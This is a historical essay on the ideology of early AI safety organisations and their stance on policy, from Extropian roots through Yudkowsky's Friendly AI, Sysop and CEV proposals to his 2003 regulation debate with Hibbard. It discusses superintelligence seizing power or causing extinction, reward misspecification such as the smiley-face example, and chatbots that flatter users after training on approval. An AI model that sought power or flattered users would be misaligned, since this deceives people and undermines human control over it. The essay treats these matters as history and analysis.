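# The culture and ideology of early AI safety organisations and their engagement with policy

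## The first organisations and the movements they came from

AI safety organisations are institutes, charities and campaign groups that work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, especially the danger that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control and end human life. Five of the earliest began work between 2000 and 2014, in the United States and England. The first founders came from transhumanism (the movement for using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan), online writing about rationality, and Oxford philosophy. Scientists and philosophers without that background joined later. The founders promised a future that would benefit all of humanity rather than one nation or group, and for years most of them kept their distance from governments. Their ideals may explain that distance, but so may money, access to officials and beliefs about how AI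 would arrive.

| Organisation | Founded | Founders | First funders | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Brian and Sabine Atkins; Peter Thiel from 2005–06 | To create a "Friendly", self-improving AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | James Martin School, University of Oxford | To study large questions about humanity's future |
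| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | No founding donor known | To study and reduce the risk of global catastrophe from any source |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Jaan Tallinn | To study and reduce risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | Jaan Tallinn; Elon Musk from 2015 | To safeguard life and develop hopeful visions of the future |

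*Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, lists Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, and Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as the key funders of AI safety up to 2012. (It lists the Cambridge centre under 2013, a year after the founders announced it.) Thiel first supported the Singularity Institute by offering to match up to $100,000 in donations over the winter of 2005–06, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

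"Friendly" in the Singularity Institute's purpose meant reliably benevolent. The institute, now called MIRI, describes its original goal more bluntly, as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The oldest AI safety organisation therefore began as a project to build the technology it now warns against. MIRI dates Yudkowsky's recognition of the danger to between 2000 and 2003.

### Transhumanism and the Extropians

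In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier, two scholars of political thought, trace transhumanism to Britain after the First World War, where the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal tied the biological remaking of humanity to socialism. After 1945 the movement's centre moved to the United States, its politics shifted towards liberalism, and computing joined biology as a means of transformation. Both before and after this shift, they argue, transhumanists generally expected more from re-engineering human nature than from designing better institutions. They also gave a leading role to a scientific or economic elite and put humanity ahead of the claims of nations and states.

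The expectation that technology would change human nature could turn people away from politics, whatever they thought of markets, because it gave them less reason to spend ten years working on a bill. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, observed that practically all political thinking treats the human condition as a constant, and rejected that assumption.

The Extropians were a mostly libertarian circle. In 1988 Max O'Connor, a British philosopher who renamed himself Max More, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. Both were students at the University of Southern California. They coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. A mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Eric Drexler, whose Foresight Institute had been preparing for nanotechnology since 1986, spoke at the first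 Extropian conference. Yudkowsky posted his early plans for building a superhuman AI to the mailing list.

Some Extropians would have kept a minimal state. On Bell and Taillandier's reading, most wanted to replace it altogether with private contracts, private police and private defence. Tom Bell proposed a settlement in international waters as a first step. Max More rejected all formal political organisation, including libertarian parties. People with these views kept away from government on principle, so tactics or a lack of funds need not explain it.

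The principle softened over successive versions of the group's creed. Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed "Spontaneous Order" as one of five principles and identified it with the free market, "a system that does not yet exist in a pure form". More described society as evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a network of autonomous agents who trade with one another. He also promised to resist anyone who used the state to impose judgments about the safety of self-experimentation, and scorned an environmentalism that "hallucinates catastrophe". Four years later, people from this milieu founded an institute that became known for predicting a catastrophe.

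In October 1998 More dropped the principle of spontaneous order. In a message headed *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) wrote that he still thought markets were usually the best way of organising things but no longer wanted to make them essential. He would accept even a moneyless system of allocation if somebody could make it work and it left people free to experiment, but not a "Stalinist transhumanism". In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More also wrote that most people without a background in theory did not understand the term, and that it might suggest Extropians liked every spontaneous order and all its products. Ten days after the first message, More (1998) announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* a near-final text that replaced the principle with "Open Society".

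The new principle favoured the rule of law. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) treated laws and economic structures as means and no particular set of them as an ultimate end. He also dropped the lines about evolving away from democracy and about hallucinated catastrophe. A more revealing change was that Extropians, whom he had called sceptical of "political solutions" in 1996, were now sceptical of "coercive political solutions". More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, kept the qualifier and limited his complaint about hierarchies to "inflexible, excessive" ones. This wording clearly leaves room for persuasion and advice, but probably still not for regulation, which rests on compulsion, so the change is smaller than the new heading suggests.

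It is also unclear how many readers moved with him. A poll of the mailing list in February and March 2002, which Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reports, found 56% calling themselves libertarian or anarchist. Another 15% chose other political visions, generally with a minimal state. James Hughes, a sociologist, was a social democrat arguing against the Extropians, and a poll of people who choose to answer is weak evidence. Still, it counts against the idea that a revised creed had changed the membership. (Hughes also dates version 3.0 to 2000; More's own messages settle the matter for 1998.)

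### The World Transhumanist Association and the political split

Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to be open to transhumanists of all political views and, as Bostrom recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), to build an academically respectable movement free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. On 8 April, Bostrom announced a working version of its founding statement to fellow transhumanists online (*Transhumanist Declaration*, 1998). The original version, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), had 22 authors, including More, Morrow and More's wife Natasha Vita-More, so the association was more an expansion of the Extropian circle than a revolt against it.

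In an early text that Hughes reproduces, the drafters described two possible tragedies, the loss of technology's benefits to "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" and the extinction of intelligent life through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. They thought openness to new technology gave humanity a better chance than bans. In March 2009 the board of Humanity+, as the association had renamed itself, adopted a version without the line about technophobia. The new version made it an urgent priority, deserving heavy funding, to reduce existential risk, meaning risk that would end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It also added a clause on what should guide policymakers.

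By then the movement had divided over the role of government. Hughes, who became the association's secretary, argued in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a "democratic transhumanism" in which the state would test new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian reply in Reason, called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded" and predicted that libertarians would win the future. Both sides had the same goal and saw the "bioconservatives", who wanted to leave human nature alone, as their main opponents, but they disagreed about whether a market would deliver the technologies safely to the poor.

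Bostrom's views were closer to Hughes's. He wanted the state to subsidise enhancements that benefit others and ban harmful ones, and he wrote that governments should coordinate against existential risks. Bell and Taillandier see this interest in concrete policy as a clear departure from the older transhumanists.

The Extropians' list and the World Transhumanist Association overlapped too much for the Singularity Institute to be traced only to the first and the Future of Humanity Institute only to the second. The Singularity Institute sponsored the association's conferences in 2004 and 2005, and Bostrom had himself been an Extropian. Separate origins would fit the Oxford group's greater readiness to advise governments, but an Oxford affiliation also gives access to government that a small charity with no university behind it would lack, whatever either group believes about the state.

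### Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became a common opponent for libertarian and social-democratic transhumanists when the magazine *Wired* published his cover story, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He said his alarm began with a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who welcomed the same future. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, understood as a call for wide public discussion and possibly a voluntary end to research in these fields.

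Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. According to Bostrom's history, other critics replied that bans were unrealistic, would deprive humanity of great benefits, and might even increase the danger by driving the work underground or to less hesitant parts of the world. That last argument depends on an empirical guess about whether other countries would stop too, and people who accepted everything Joy wrote about the hazards could still use it to reject his remedy.

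Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, on 27 July 2000, less than four months after Joy's article appeared. They shared Joy's fear of extinction but rejected his conclusion. They thought that somebody would build a superhuman AI, so someone careful should do it first and make it benevolent. Joy's article did not prompt this idea, as Yudkowsky had published his Singularitarian Principles, which favoured working directly towards greater-than-human intelligence, on 1 January. The founders' plan was an engineering project that required little from legislators. MIRI has since adopted a stricter position than relinquishment. It now calls for a halt to all AI development until someone solves the problem of aligning such machines with human values, and in 2025 it drafted an international agreement to that end.

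The Extropians' response conflicted with their anti-political creed. In 2001 Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, which Hughes describes as a political action committee, to defend new technologies against Joy, Greenpeace, the Green party and others. Hughes predicted that real campaigns would force its members to deal with party politics and the state's role in funding science. The coalition was still taking shape when he wrote, so it shows little about what Extropians would have done with money and staff, though it suggests that a threat to their aims could bring them into politics faster than a change in their principles would.

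### Humanist, cosmopolitan and utopian commitments

Three commitments recur in these documents. One is the humanist view that value and authority rest with human beings as such, not with a god, a nation or a machine. In version 3.0, More expressed part of this view when he favoured "values centered on our well being rather than on an external religious authority".

The cosmopolitan commitment is the view that AI should serve all people equally, whatever their country or group. The later version of the Transhumanist Declaration states this commitment in a general form, without limiting it to AI, when it calls on policymakers to show "concern for the interests and dignity of all people around the globe".

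The utopian commitment is the hope that advanced technology can end death, poverty and suffering and lead to a far better form of life. The same declaration expresses the hope of "overcoming aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". Although he shared this hope, More disliked the word "utopia", which to him meant a finished plan for a perfect society.

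A person can hold all three commitments, but they are in tension. More calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" in the same paragraph where he sides with the humanists. If people are only a stage, it is hard to see why final authority should stay with them. The declaration also extends concern to artificial minds, so a future in which machines flourish while humans dwindle could satisfy a utopian but horrify a humanist. The roboticist Hans Moravec, keynote speaker at the first Extropian conference, was fairly cheerful about that outcome. Hughes quotes him as telling a critic that what people do hardly matters, since they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

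Another conflict is over who decides. If a small group built a benevolent machine that shared its benefits equally among everyone on Earth, it would fully meet the cosmopolitan commitment. But it would probably not meet the humanist one, because several billion people would have had no say in the most important decision ever made about them. Bell and Taillandier find faith in a technical elite throughout transhumanism, and this faith makes the problem easy for people in the movement to overlook.

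### Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The first founders came from transhumanism, but later recruits and much of the later money came through newer movements. The rationalist community is the network of people around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the Extropians' list, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong grew from Yudkowsky's posts there. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Longtermism, which emerged from it, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future may contain vastly more people than the present, even a small cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh large benefits to people now alive, and this reasoning led philanthropists to AI.

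Critics see these movements as one ideology under several names. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who told Truthout of having long shared the worldview, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, goes further and describes a strategy of replacing transhumanism's optimism with talk of safety and existential risk while advocating the same technologies. A LessWrong post, *Transhumanism and AI*, accepts that AI safety has transhumanist roots but does not consider this discrediting. It compares the technophiles who developed AI safety to civil engineers who care about collapses but still want bridges.

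Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky each belong to several of these circles, so the overlap in people is clear. The claim of a strategy fits the dates poorly, because Yudkowsky turned to the dangers of AI between 2000 and 2003 and Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, years before effective altruism had a name or a budget. Gleiberman's account may fit the period of large grants better than the founding period. The acronym also groups More's anarcho-capitalist readers with Hughes's social democrats, which hides the disagreement that matters most for dealings with government.

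### Four kinds of policy engagement

"Engagement with policy" can mean several activities, and an organisation may take up one while refusing the others. One is expert advice, which means giving officials and legislators reports, testimony or private briefings. It requires credentials or contacts but little money. Another is placing staff in government, which means training or paying people who then work in ministries, agencies or legislators' offices. A funder can do this from a distance, and the public may never notice.

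Public campaigning uses open letters, books, advertising or protest to influence public opinion first and officials second. MIRI began campaigning in 2023, after working mainly on research and field-building for two decades. Electoral spending supports or opposes candidates, and it requires taking sides within one country.

The four also differ in how well they fit the founding commitments. An adviser can offer the same paper to every government, but an official owes loyalty to one state, and a donor to candidates helps decide who runs it. Those two roles are harder to reconcile with a promise to serve all people equally.

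## The Singularity Institute's founding programme, 2000 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a plan for the Singularity Institute nearly seven months before he and the Atkinses founded it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using each improvement to help make the next, until it passed human ability. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that follows. He wanted the seed AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

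Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. This set the programme's deadline, because he wanted a superhuman AI to exist before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. Fear of extinction was therefore part of the programme from the start, and AI was meant to prevent it.

In the plan, government was mainly an obstacle. He wrote that the easiest path would need rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in the project and "no interference from politicians". He told supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if that failed. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet, partly because such a visible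 project would attract regulators and protesters.

He expected most of the money to come from a few large donors, eventually Silicon Valley millionaires. After the founding, he marked much of the plan obsolete because he now thought a private research team could build the seed AI without the open-source industry he had first imagined.

### The Singularitarian Principles

On 1 January 2000, the same day as the plan, Yudkowsky (2000) published *The Singularitarian Principles*, a creed for people who shared the plan's goal. He called them Singularitarians and set out nine principles. Four define the term, and the other five describe what most Singularitarians believe. A person can reject some of those five and still be a Singularitarian.

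Globalism, one of the four defining principles, requires a Singularitarian to accept the same fate as the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky argued that someone who wants to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind wants a Singularity but is not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian and might as well support a dictatorship. He did not require altruism, and a person could be "in it for the godhood" if she believed godhood was open to everyone. She could even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, provided she expected to die too.

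This is an odd version of the cosmopolitan commitment, because it promises only equality. Yudkowsky also thought that equality would come about without anyone arranging it. He wrote that any technology this powerful would relate to all humans in exactly the same way, and that the ideological differences between them "wouldn't raise a blip". On that forecast, nobody needs institutions to divide the benefits, but if it is wrong, the only safeguard is the goodwill of whoever develops the technology first.

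He called his utopian hope Apotheosis. He wanted "endless growth for every human being" and a permanent end to death, cruelty, poverty and tyranny. He noted that about 150,000 people die every day, and that he could face this fact because he was working to end it. He never promised that Apotheosis would happen, since superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people.

The principle of Solidarity is mostly about speed. Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity "as fast as possible", because somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also opposed delay because people would die of old age in the meantime, and he wanted to save his four grandparents, who were all still alive. Even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity,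 he wrote, creating one might be a goal that all of humanity could share, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Most of the six billion people alive at the time would surely have disagreed, and the principle did not require anyone to consult them.

Under the principle of Independence, each Singularitarian pursues the goal as her own and owes obedience to nobody, including Yudkowsky and the institute. Yudkowsky wrote that an organisation of a thousand people is a "common delusion" that may be useful but has no moral force. He was discussing the movement's own bodies, but the same reasoning would leave a parliament with little authority. He warned that the principle might reflect his personal philosophy more than the other principles did.

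Nonsuppression is the principle that bears most directly on policy. Singularitarians do not try to stop the technologies they fear. Yudkowsky opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology even though he believed it would inevitably lead to a short, planetwide war. He traced the community's dislike of bans to anarcho-capitalist transhumanism and libertarian science fiction, but wrote that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gave four arguments against suppression. First, a ban in the democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorist groups. Second, transhumanists who feared one another's favourite technologies would waste their effort on sabotage. Third, a law on nanotechnology would make a law on AI more likely, because panic spreads. Fourth, nobody understands enough to steer the future by suppression, which he compared to steering a car by shooting out the tyres.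 Three of the four arguments are predictions that evidence could disprove. Yudkowsky did accept controls on the spread of dangerous technologies, as with nuclear weapons.

### When AI became a danger

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of the organisation's Wikipedia article, gives the usual date of 2005 for the institute's turn to the risks of AI. Yudkowsky's writings put the change earlier and show it happening in stages.

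As a teenager, Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled making a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen, which led him to think he need only create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". On that assumption there is no harm in building such a machine quickly, but without it, a mind can be brilliant and indifferent to people, so its makers have to build in benevolence deliberately. He wrote that he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, which, given his birth in September 1979, was between the autumn of 1999 and the autumn of 2000, close to the Institute's founding.

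In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on his main technical paper to write a short supplement on making an AI benevolent. Eight months later the supplement was twice as long as the rest of the paper. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced it on 18 April. The surviving text of the *Singularitarian Principles* carries a revision date of 19 April. In it he still thought that superintelligent probably meant "super-ethical", but he no longer assumed that a super-ethical AI would be kind to humans, and he kept the advice about speed.

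In the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called AI an existential risk and warned that most forms of unfriendly AI would cause sudden extinction. (The surviving edition cites Bostrom's article on existential risk under its publication year, 2002, so Yudkowsky either had a draft or added the reference later.) Yet he was still optimistic about the work involved, expecting even a reckless project to need less than a tenth as many programmer-hours for friendliness as for the rest of the AI.

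That optimism did not last. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. By May 2004 he was saying that the hard part of the enterprise was designing a goal system that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species", and that wiping out the species was the easier problem. Late 2002 is therefore a better date than 2005 for the change in his thinking, though the organisation's public image may have taken longer to change. In 2004 he still intended to build a superintelligence, but he now saw the danger as somebody less careful finishing first.

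### The Sysop Scenario

*Creating Friendly AI* describes what Yudkowsky thought a successful project would lead to, which he called the "Sysop Scenario". "Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. He reached the idea by objecting to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many independent communities called polises.

Yudkowsky asked why such a world would stay peaceful. If each new superintelligence founded its own community, most might be harmless, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would swallow everyone who lacked an impregnable defence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. But if defence always beat attack, nobody could stop a community whose rulers created and tortured trillions of victims. He argued that a single benevolent system underlying the whole Solar System, and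 later all human space, would solve both problems. It would leave people alone unless they tried to harm others. Everyone alive could choose between staying on Earth and uploading with "a six-billionth share of the Solar System", and money would make no difference.

A machine would then have the last word on the use of force, which is hard to reconcile with the humanist commitment. Yudkowsky answered that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that a mind without this history need not share that tendency. He saw no good reason why a friendly AI should not gain as much power as it could, as fast as it could, but he conceded that this depended entirely on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power. He also denied that the programmers would be choosing the scenario. It was his prediction of what a well-meaning superintelligence would decide, and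 he said he would abandon it if someone showed that neither the ace of spades nor the unreachable tyrants were a real problem.

### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

The next chapter, on policy, opens with a warning about how people handle risks they cannot bear to think about. Suppose one course carries a 20% chance of extinction, while another offers a 5% chance of avoiding the danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The second course carries an 85.5% chance of extinction (0.95 × 0.90), but a person who finds every such risk equally unacceptable may prefer it because it offers hope of complete safety. Yudkowsky thought that calls to stop AI followed this pattern.

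He then rated three policies and gave regulation a minus sign. He thought a committee or Congress would enforce whichever rules sounded most plausible to it, and almost every proposal he had heard was for some unbreakable law, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, to restrain a machine presumed to want to rebel. He considered these proposals useless or worse. An inspector could check whether a nanotechnology project followed the Foresight Institute's design guidelines, but not whether AI programmers had deceived themselves about their own motives. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could verify and that would also guarantee a friendly AI. He compared this to legally requiring good programming style, since a programmer who does not understand the idea will write code that only looks right.

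He conceded that a review board could do some good without understanding the problem better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, if at least one leading project were less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the better projects, and he preferred to trust "the selection process whereby the smartest researchers have the most advanced projects". He also objected on moral grounds that having a bright idea does not entitle anyone to power over others.

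Yudkowsky also gave a minus to relinquishment, Bill Joy's proposal. He objected to Joy's "we" because, even if the United States and most other countries agreed to stop, computers would keep getting cheaper and would bring AI within reach of a defiant state, then a faction, then a lone programmer. He suggested that advocates first try relinquishing nuclear weapons worldwide as a test case. He also argued that cheaper computing made delay worse, because it reduces the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make one friendly.

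Yudkowsky favoured selective support, which means picking the technology one wants and speeding it up. The institute was already doing this by running its own project and urging others to adopt its ideas. He pointed out that selective support, unlike a law, can bring its first benefits before its supporters reach a threshold of political power. This is a sound point for a charity with very few staff, but it makes it hard to tell whether the institute chose this approach out of conviction or because its resources were limited. An organisation that believed in regulation but had the same budget might have made the same choice.

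One passage in the chapter is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Yudkowsky wrote that if computing power became so abundant that crude methods worked, humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred. That looks like a reason to limit the number of projects, but he did not draw that conclusion, because he thought outlawing the research would put fringe groups and rogue states that cared less about safety in the lead.

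### The exchange with Bill Hibbard

Two years later, on 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, posted a critique of this chapter to two mailing lists, including SL4, where supporters of the institute (SIAI) met. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) began with politics. Hibbard argued that the most powerful AIs would run on the five-billion-dollar computers of wealthy organisations rather than the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. Corporations would build them to value profit, and governments to value political and military power. Individual researchers might have the breakthrough ideas and mean well, but their employers would own the results, or the state would seize them. He believed that only a strong public movement, acting through a regulator that monitored development,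 could make these organisations build AI in the interests of all humans.

Yudkowsky replied within hours that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He rejected the claim that the powerful would try to capture the Singularity, writing, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI any chosen set of values also knows how to give it values that fairly represent the species, and would be able to see the case for cooperation. In his view, anyone without that understanding who tried to build an AI for profit or conquest would lose control of it and die with everyone else, so people quarrelling over an AI's values were quarrelling over "who gets to commit suicide".

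He then listed six assumptions that he found behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them:

1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone works from much the same theory.
3. No AI will improve itself rapidly into a superintelligence, so there is no decisive "first" AI, only a gradual arrival of new forces in society.
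4. Giving an AI whatever morality one likes is an easy problem.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. Officials can understand the choices on which the public and the builders disagree, and the public's stake in those choices outweighs the builders' greater competence.

Without the last of these, he added, "there's nothing worth voting on".

The list's members were only partly fair to Hibbard. In a reply on 26 May, he said that he too expected intelligence to rise very quickly eventually, but only after years or decades of slower progress, which would give the public time to act. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, had identified this difference over speed as the crux. Hibbard put the burden on designers to satisfy regulators, rather than expecting officials to tell whether an AI was safe simply by examining its design. He thought many of the regulators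 would be very able, and cited the scientists of the Manhattan Project as proof that governments can employ such people. He considered a ban technically impossible, but thought the public would never tolerate unregulated AI once machines began to surprise it. He judged the probability of an unsafe outcome without regulation to be close to 1. He expected projects that defied the rules to be slowed down by having to hide their computers and staff.

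On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged advocates of AI regulation to propose one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no advocate had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard proposed a rule on 29 May. Any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations a second "must have 'human happiness' as its only initial reinforcement value", meaning the only thing its training rewards. A machine counted as learning if its responses to inputs changed over time. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would supply the reward. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, which he hoped was high enough to exclude most ordinary computing and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Exemptions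 could be sought for harmless learning systems above the limit.

Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project with several competing designs could build learning machines above the limit. Chips more powerful than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would shut down if someone linked too many of them without an inspection certificate, or the government would restrict their sale to inspected computing centres. The police would cultivate informers, and treaties would set up an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the looser scheme, private projects could also obtain licences, with inspectors working inside their design teams. Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation and that professionals would need to refine these proposals. He cared more about consent, arguing that anyone who respected people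 enough to want a safe Singularity for them should also let them decide on it.

Hibbard later wrote on the page with his critique that the institute's side had shown "contempt for the democratic process", and he compared them to Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky's first reply does not fully support this charge. He doubted the competence of governments but wanted the AI to represent the whole species, though he left the designers to work out what fair representation meant.

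### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky described the kind of fairness he had in mind. He distinguished what people decide from what they would want if they understood the situation. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. He thought a friendly AI should extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together.

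It should then act only where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He wanted the system to require less agreement for a warning than for a positive command, so that it would "listen carefully for 'no'". If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should fail visibly and shut down safely. He meant the scheme only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. Within two days of writing it, he decided that his rules about degrees of agreement did not belong in that starting point.

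The proposal is a serious attempt to reconcile the three founding commitments. Everyone counts from the start, and the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Authority comes from human minds. But the proposal severely strains the humanist commitment, because nobody actually votes. Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea for the time being, because people's decisions do not match their deeper wishes, and he expected voting to take over as people grew wiser. Until then, the machine would determine what people really wanted. He acknowledged the difficulty, writing that among humans, nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests.

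One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting values. He tested this on an extreme case in which al-Qaeda programmers were clever enough to build a friendly AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They would tell him to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what a wiser version of himself would want, and include the whole world in the calculation. Yudkowsky argued that both sides should take this advice, and that each could accept it because it would want the other to follow it.

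The argument works only for builders who already doubt themselves, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He set aside projects whose leaders just wanted to own the world, then asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over. In 2003 he had been sure that they would not, but now he wrote "I honestly don't know" and hoped that shared ignorance would be enough for cooperation. Later, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restricted the idea to people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with complicated goals.

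In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the institute still discounted politics before the Singularity. He argued that its plan made sense only if it built the first true AI, and he could not imagine it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Defense Department or the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project, as it had tried to suppress a Wisconsin professor's encryption device in 1977. He also defended his happiness rule against Yudkowsky's warning that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine unable to tell a person from a drawing was hardly a superintelligence. This partly misses the point, since a machine may be able to distinguish the two and still pursue the drawing if its training rewarded the wrong thing.

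### How the premises fared

Hibbard was right about ownership. As of 2026, a few very large companies and their well-funded partners, including Google and Microsoft, run the most capable systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars. He also predicted that the dangerous AIs would form "close personal relations with huge numbers of people", which is a fair description of chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. The institute did not build a seed AI by 2010 or afterwards, and the nanotechnological war that justified its hurry has not happened.

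Yudkowsky was right to warn, in his first reply to Hibbard, that people with enough computing power might "brute-force AI with no real understanding of it". Developers now train huge networks on huge amounts of data and cannot reliably read a system's values from its inner workings, so an inspector would struggle to do it for them. His doubts about rewarding happiness have also held up. Companies now train chatbots partly on human approval, a method much closer to Hibbard's rule than to anything in *Creating Friendly AI*, and the chatbots are known to flatter users. But this history weakens his reason for trusting the market in talent, because the leading projects got ahead without solving the problem he expected their brilliance to solve.

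The disagreement over speed is still open. Capabilities have grown over years, through successive products from rival firms, and governments have had time to respond. This fits Hibbard's slower path, though a rapid takeoff could still follow. Hibbard was wrong about other things. He argued that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses without seeing, hearing, smelling and touching them, yet language models trained mostly on text reason about horses fairly well. He also hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing, which has not happened.

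Hibbard's draft rule used computing power as a trigger for oversight, an idea that has since become law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it. But Hibbard's own number would be far too low today. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, so one chip would reach his limit for a dangerous machine. Yudkowsky's demand for an enforceable rule was fair, and Hibbard's answer was better than Yudkowsky had predicted, though the rule would have needed constant revision.

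Yudkowsky's written argument rested mostly on technical beliefs. He and Hibbard both wanted an AI that served all of humanity, so this cosmopolitan ideal cannot explain why only Hibbard wanted a regulator. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he might change his mind and "write it off as ordinary politics" if AI turned out to involve choices that officials could understand and voters disputed. The ideal did support his position in one way, because a person who is sure that the builders will share everything equally has less reason to ask who they are.

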